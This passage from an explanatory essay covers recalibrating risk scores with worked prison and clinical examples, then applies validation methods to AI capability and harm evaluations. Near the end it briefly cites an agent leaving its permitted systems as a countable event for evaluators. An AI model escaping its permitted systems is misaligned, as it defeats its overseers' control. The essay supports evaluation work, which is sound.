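3. **Refitted weights.** The indicators stay the same, but each gets a new weight.
4. **New score.** The developer adds or replaces indicators.

The first two leave the order of cases unchanged, provided the new slope is positive, so they can't improve the AUC. They also work on scores from complicated machine-learning models. Efthimiou and colleagues describe a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicted recovery from stroke and needed recalibration on new patients. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to its predictions without changing the trees.

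Case A needs only a new intercept. Adding ln 0.5, or −0.69, to everyone's log odds turns the old predictions of 5%, 15% and 40% into 2.6%, 8.1% and 25%, which are the true rates.

Case B needs more.

| Repair in Case B | Low | Medium | High | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 40% | 0.63 |
| New intercept (+0.77) | 10.2% | 27.7% | 59.1% | 0.63 |
| New intercept (−0.02) and slope (0.61) | 14.0% | 25.4% | 43.3% | 0.63 |
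| New rate for each band | 14.5% | 23.5% | 46.0% | 0.63 |
| *True rate* | *14.5%* | *23.5%* | *46.0%* | |

A new intercept corrects the predicted total, but the prediction for the high band goes from 6 points too low to 13 points too high. Adding a slope brings the prediction for every band within 3 points of the actual rate. But even perfectly calibrated probabilities would leave the AUC at 0.63, because nothing in the score relates to missed appointments.

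A new indicator could help with that. Suppose 20% of the people in every band missed appointments during an earlier sentence. They have a 40% chance of missing one this time, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, so the average is still 10%. Splitting each band by whether people missed earlier appointments gives six groups and raises the AUC to 0.76. But this would be a new score, and the service would have to validate it from the beginning.

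In Case C, the best repair is to correct the indicators by removing the entries that police would once have settled with a warning. People then return to their old bands, and the old probabilities apply again. If staff can't remove those entries, the service can attach the new rates of 5%, 8.3% and 25% to the bands, but the AUC stays at 0.69.

### Three published cases

J-ACCESS is a Japanese model that predicts serious heart problems within three years from age, diabetes and two results of a heart scan. Petretta, Megna and colleagues (2023), in *External validation and update of the J-ACCESS model in an Italian cohort*, tested it on 3,623 patients in Naples and found that it underestimated their risk. Of the Italian patients, 8.2% had an event, compared with 4.3% in the Japanese study. The researchers then tried three ways of repairing the model, using the same data.

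| Version | Average error | Largest error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4 points | 22.6 points | 0.664 |
| New intercept | 2.4 points | 35.4 points | 0.664 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.5 points | 3.9 points | 0.664 |
| Refitted weights | 0.3 points | 3.3 points | 0.666 |

The new intercept reduced the average error but increased the largest one, much as in Case B. Adding a slope of 0.56 removed most of the error, and refitting all the weights gained almost nothing more. Petretta and colleagues measured the errors on the same patients they used for the repairs, so the true errors are probably somewhat larger. They also conclude that the model has limited value for their patients even after repair. Its AUC is a modest 0.66, which recalibration can't raise.

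A model for Kawasaki disease, which inflames children's blood vessels, shows why it is important to find the cause of an error before repairing it. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) predict which children have medium or giant coronary aneurysms. They developed the model in Suzhou, where 2.4% of 2,334 children had them, and tested it in Fuzhou, where 9.7% of 443 children did. The observed-to-expected ratio in Fuzhou was 0.21, so the model predicted almost five times as many cases as occurred. A new intercept brought the ratio to 1.00 but left the AUC at 0.689. The slope also stayed at about 0.7, so the model still overstated the higher risks.

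The researchers oversampled the rare cases during training, which explains the error better than the difference in incidence they blame. Oversampling raised the share of children with aneurysms in the training data from 2.4% to 49%. The difference in incidence would produce the opposite error, because a model that had learned a rate of 2.4% should predict too few cases where the rate is 9.7%. The uncorrected model overpredicted even more in Suzhou, where the ratio was 0.054.

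The researchers corrected the model for Suzhou with a separate intercept. By a rough calculation, the corrected model would have predicted a rate just under 3% in Fuzhou, less than a third of the true rate. So a hospital whose incidence differs from both cities' couldn't safely use either intercept and would need to estimate its own.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, predict which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. Their model's AUC was 0.896 in held-out patients at the original hospital and 0.892 at a second hospital. At the second hospital, however, the calibration slope was 0.304, and the model predicted an average risk of 24.1% when the observed rate was 14.8%. If the published intercept of −0.841 and the slope come from the same fitted line, a prediction of 80% should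 have been about 40%, and a prediction of 1% about 10%.

The model was already poorly calibrated at the original hospital. Its slope there was 0.366, which means its predictions were far too extreme. On average it predicted too little risk at that hospital and too much at the second. The second hospital had only 18 patients with the outcome, too few to estimate a slope with any precision. Tan and colleagues say that hospitals would need to recalibrate the model locally before using its probabilities, but they don't report a recalibrated version.

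### When prevention makes a good score look wrong

All of these repairs assume that the outcomes show what the score was meant to predict. They may not if people acted on the score. Suppose the prison service closely supervises everyone in the high band, and this cuts their reoffending rate from 40% to 20%. The number of events falls from 115 to 95, and the AUC falls from 0.73 to 0.67. A developer who recalibrates the score will then assign a 20% risk to the high band.

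That figure is correct for people under close supervision. But if the service reserves close supervision for people with a risk above 30%, it will now withdraw that supervision from the whole band, and reoffending will go back to 40%. The same flaw affected the child-welfare model that rated families as low risk because services had helped them.

The opposite error is also possible. If supervising officers also catch offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the high band's recorded rate rises, and the score can look accurate partly because officers were watching the people it flagged.

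One warning sign is a shortfall that appears only among people who received the intervention. In Case A, by contrast, reoffending falls in every band, including the unsupervised ones. The agency can check for this sign only if it records who received which intervention.

If there aren't enough supervision places for everyone, assigning them by lottery gives the clearest answer. Suppose the service draws lots for 50 places among the 100 people in the high band. If 20 of the 50 people without a place reoffend, and 10 of the 50 with one do, the score's 40% was right and supervision halves the risk. With groups this small, the true rate without supervision could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, so the service would have to pool several years of results.

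If a lottery is unacceptable, the service can compare people just above and just below the cut-off for supervision, although the result applies only to people near the cut-off. It can also fit a model that predicts what would happen without supervision. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) covers this approach, which statisticians call counterfactual prediction. The model needs records of why some people received supervision and others did not. If officers chose people based on something they didn't record, the estimate will be biased.

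### The same steps for AI systems

To check whether a capability score transports to new AI models, evaluators should hold out whole generations of models, because a random split leaves close relatives of the test models in the development data. Medical researchers use a similar method, which Efthimiou and colleagues call internal-external validation. They leave out one cluster of patients, such as those at one hospital, fit a prediction model on the rest, test it on the omitted cluster, and repeat for the other clusters. For AI, each cluster could be the models from one developer or those released in the same half-year, but to test forecasting, evaluators should fit only on earlier models and test on later ones.

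Related models also count for less than their number suggests. If n models come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Twenty models in five families of four, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about six. An evaluator who treats them as 20 will report intervals that are much too narrow.

When the tasks change, evaluators can rerun old models on the new tasks. The old models serve as anchor items because their abilities haven't changed. METR, for example, has time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 on both its old and new tasks. Testing a dozen models of different ability would show whether the new tasks lengthen every horizon by the same factor or affect strong models more. The comparison is fair only if each model gets the same tools and budget as before. Evaluators also need access to the old models,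 so developers who withdraw a model from sale should keep a copy for testing.

These methods can show whether a score still measures ability. For harm, several of the steps fail.

| Step | When the outcome is ability on other tasks | When the outcome is harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count reclassified cases | Apply both versions of a threshold to stored test results | Almost no recorded harms to recount |
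| 2. Compare populations | Possible, but with few independent models | Same |
| 3. Test items | Possible with unpublished anchor items or rerun models | Shows nothing about the link from ability to harm |
| 4. Validate | Run the remaining tasks | Fails |
| 5. Reweight old outcomes | Fails for models stronger than any earlier one | Fails |

Step 5 fails for the strongest new models, even when the outcome is ability, because no old model resembles them and so none can be given a large weight. When the outcome is harm, there are also hardly any old outcomes to reweight.

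Waiting for more data won't make step 4 possible soon. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 models cause a serious harm, an evaluator would need to see about 300 independent models cause none. An evaluator also can't recalibrate a score on a record with no harms, because the intercept that best fits zero events is minus infinity, which would put every model's risk at exactly zero.

Prevention makes the record even harder to interpret. If a developer restricts access after a high score and no harm follows, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction prevented harm or the score was too high, unless the developer publishes which safeguards it applied and when.

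Evaluators can still validate and recalibrate a score against events that happen more often, such as a novice completing a task in a trial or an agent leaving its permitted systems. Fifty thousand runs of one agent can give a usable rate for that agent, but they count as only one case for judging whether the score will work for the next model, because they all come from a single model.
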